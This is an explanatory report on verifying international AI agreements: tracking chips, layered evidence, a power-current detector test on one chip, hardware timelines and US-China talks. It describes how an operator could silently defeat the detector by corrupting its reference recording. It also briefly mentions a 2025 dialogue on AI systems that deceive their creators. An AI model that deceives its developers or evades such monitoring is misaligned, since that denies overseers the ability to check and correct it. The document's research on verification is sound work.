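States do not always need verification before they will sign an agreement that limits them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of it, so the convention is hardly an encouraging model for AI.

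Computing is also harder to check than nuclear testing. A nuclear explosion scatters debris or shakes the ground, and it has few innocent explanations. The same AI chips can carry out a banned training run in the morning and power a customer-service chatbot in the afternoon, with only the software and data changed. Inspectors can check much of a missile treaty by counting missiles, but counting chips shows how much computing power a country has without showing how it is used. To learn that, inspectors would need evidence much closer to the secrets that states and companies want to protect.

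### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declared computing was used as its owner claims, for example that a data centre trained the model it reported and that the model passed the required tests. The second is to check for significant undeclared computing, either in hidden data centres or during unaccounted-for hours at known ones.

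States could check each other's declared computing with many of the methods that work for checking developers, such as repeating a sample of the computation. But they would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the results, and their opponent would be a government with physical control of the chips.

Inspectors would have to add up unexplained chip-hours over time and across sites. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 5 million chip-hours, and a data centre has 20,000 chips, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove what the chips were doing for 80% of that time, about 2.9 million chip-hours remain unexplained. That is too few for a banned run in one month but enough in two. Gaps at different sites matter too, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several data centres.

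*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes finding hidden data centres by tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and then check that it stays where its owner says it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen facilities made chips of the relevant generations in 2023. This small number makes it practical to register new chips, but the register would miss any that a state had bought or smuggled in before it began.

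### Combining weak evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence because no single method covers both tasks reliably. They drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The first three layers are hardware-enabled mechanisms.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
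| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings | Analysis probably needs a separate, trusted set of computers |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Results depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
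| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties can rarely check it |

If three layers were independent and each had a 70% chance of catching a violation, all three together would miss it less than 3% of the time. But a government that frightens whistleblowers into silence can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview, and then two layers fail for the same reason. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as "largely independent", which is a reasonable design aim, but no one has measured whether it is true.

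Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the long run because they could outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they found. They are much more cautious about the present. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and a determined state could probably get around the chip-based layers until research advances. The layers that rely on people could start sooner. They also warn that monitoring could expose secrets or concentrate power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

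### Inspectors in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. To check where chips are, for example, engineers could build a chip that answers signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay in each answer would limit how far the chip could be from that server. This reveals little about the owner, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. Inspectors could instead start immediately by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

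Physical access also makes it possible to limit what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still send text to users, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed for a big training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But training methods are changing. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but a limit that works today might need tightening every year.

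Inspections need many skilled people and, as Ansari notes, do not provide continuous monitoring. They also replace a technical problem with a political one, because a government must let a rival's inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings. Scher and Thiergart accept this and assume substantial political will, so their argument is most useful for a crisis in which governments suddenly want an agreement and cannot wait for better chips.

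### An experiment on one chip

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether methods for recognising AI training still worked when the operator tried to disguise the training. Several researchers have since done so. In the most recent test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) monitored a single Nvidia H200 chip from the outside.

Kimpson clamped a probe to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering prompts or training a small model of 168 million parameters. A chip draws current in a different pattern for each kind of work. Kimpson trained a detector only on the permitted patterns, idling and answering prompts, so it would flag anything else. This is an advantage over detectors trained on examples of cheating, which may miss tricks their designers did not think of. In two earlier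 studies that Kimpson cites, detection fell below 50% for some unfamiliar forms of disguise.

On the test day, Kimpson hid short bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among the permitted work. The detector caught all 188 scored bursts. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the rest was 3.0 seconds. Across all the recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways.

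There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. There were no false alarms while it answered prompts, but that period lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate during such work could be as high as about six an hour.

The detector's greatest weakness is its reference, a recording of permitted work that it uses to learn what is normal and to set its alarm threshold. Inspectors have to make this recording on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may accept training as normal or set the threshold too high. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding about a minute and a half of training to a reference of roughly half an hour completely hid the hardest case.

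Kimpson calls this a silent failure because the corrupted detector raises no extra alarms on permitted work, so it seems to work well. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idling out of the data that taught the detector what was normal, but kept it in the data that set the threshold, the detector missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the alarm was on for almost the whole time that the chip was idle, which inspectors would at least notice.

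Inspectors can look for silent failures by running some training themselves and checking that the alarm goes off. This test can still mislead them, because a detector with a slightly raised threshold may catch obvious training but miss well-hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the reference recording and test the detector with work that closely resembles what a cheat would do. He compares the problem to warhead verification, where inspectors compare each weapon with a template and must first establish that the template is genuine. The sensor's results are only as good as the inspectors' control over the reference recording, so inspectors still need physical access.

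A data centre would be much harder to monitor than one chip. Frontier models train on many thousands of chips, and Kimpson did not test whether one probe could cover several. If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at the rate in the experiment, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. A commercial operator also runs many models under changing demand, and the reference would have to include every kind of work. When Kimpson made a short reference from a single day, the detector flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. The disguises in the experiment also did not adapt to the detector, as a well-funded state's would.

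An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a weather simulation. Kimpson likens it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not establish a violation. That seems the right role for such a sensor, and it suits the layered approach, in which inspectors use power supply readings to decide where to look and whom to interview.

### How long the hardware would take

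Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness and found that those most needed for treaties are among the least mature. These include counters inside chips that measure how much computing the chips do, cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, and controls that stop a chip from breaking the rules. All of them still need research. Physical inspection is the only verification method that Ansari rates as fully deployable now.

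Ansari cites an estimate that counters inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips. If work had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the counters would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. AI may speed up the design work, but replacing millions of installed chips would still take factories, money and time. Meanwhile, chip production may spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the same features everywhere.

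Attaching a device to existing chips could avoid some of the delay. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford and other institutions, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some of them on existing hardware. This is compatible with Ansari's finding, because agreements differ in what they require. States can already count the chips in a declared building, but they can't yet prove that a rival's chips did no forbidden training over the past year.

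### What the organisers did next

The scientists who met in Venice kept working on verification, though not at every meeting. At the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025, which focused on AI systems that deceive their creators, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to IDAIS. Unlike the Beijing red lines, the Shanghai wording requires that others be able to check compliance, which brings it closer to something a treaty could contain. The signatories also met senior Chinese officials, and two of them worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

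The London meeting in 2026 turned to cyberattacks and biological misuse. Its signatories warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Tsinghua IIIS lists the priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on leading models and improving evaluations. It does not list checks between states. The change of subject may have been practical, since rival governments can both gain from stopping criminals and terrorists without trusting each other much.

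The Safe AI Forum returned to verification on 24 November 2026 with *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) use past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together. They want governments to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and they discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. These seem to correspond roughly to the audits, software and chip mechanisms in the Venice statement. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

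### Whether joint research would help a rival

Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. Joint work could leak secrets, help a rival build more capable models or let it plant a hidden weakness in shared equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of safety research by such risks and finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Two of its authors, Saad Siddiqui and Conor McGurk, worked for the Safe AI Forum and had signed the Venice statement, so they were not neutral about such cooperation.

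Their conclusion is still plausible. Knowing how to measure the current in a chip's power supply does little to help anyone train a better model, and researchers can develop the method on a small open model without using either country's secrets. Hidden weaknesses are a greater danger, because a sensor or security chip would eventually be installed in a sensitive data centre. Each side could reduce that danger by inspecting the design and testing randomly chosen devices, but neither could rule it out. Both sides would also learn from joint research where a method fails. In Kimpson's experiment, for example, a cheat could use the advice on protecting the reference to work out what to attack. Publishing such weaknesses is probably still better than relying on a detector that only the cheat knows how to defeat.

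### What governments have agreed to

Governments have so far agreed to much less than the researchers propose. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, November 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed. The United States and China were not among them. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Without common limits, states have little to verify about each other.

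UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities during the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, November 2026) reports that he later asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight. Such oversight would need some form of verification, but his appeal is not binding.

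The United States and China are holding direct talks on AI safety, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as one of the most important results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. In September the two governments agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* referred to a formal dialogue and an emergency communication channel.

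An emergency channel is closer to the Venice proposal for emergency preparedness than to its proposal for verification. Each side decides what to report, so the channel can work without inspections. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it could not show that a country had stayed within a limit on training.

Some people in both countries want to go further. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Dong, at Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* for tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that outsiders can check. Neither IFP nor Dong speaks for a government.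 Washington and Beijing do not appear to have announced a joint trial of sensors on a small group of chips, which would require more of them than an emergency channel but far less than a treaty.
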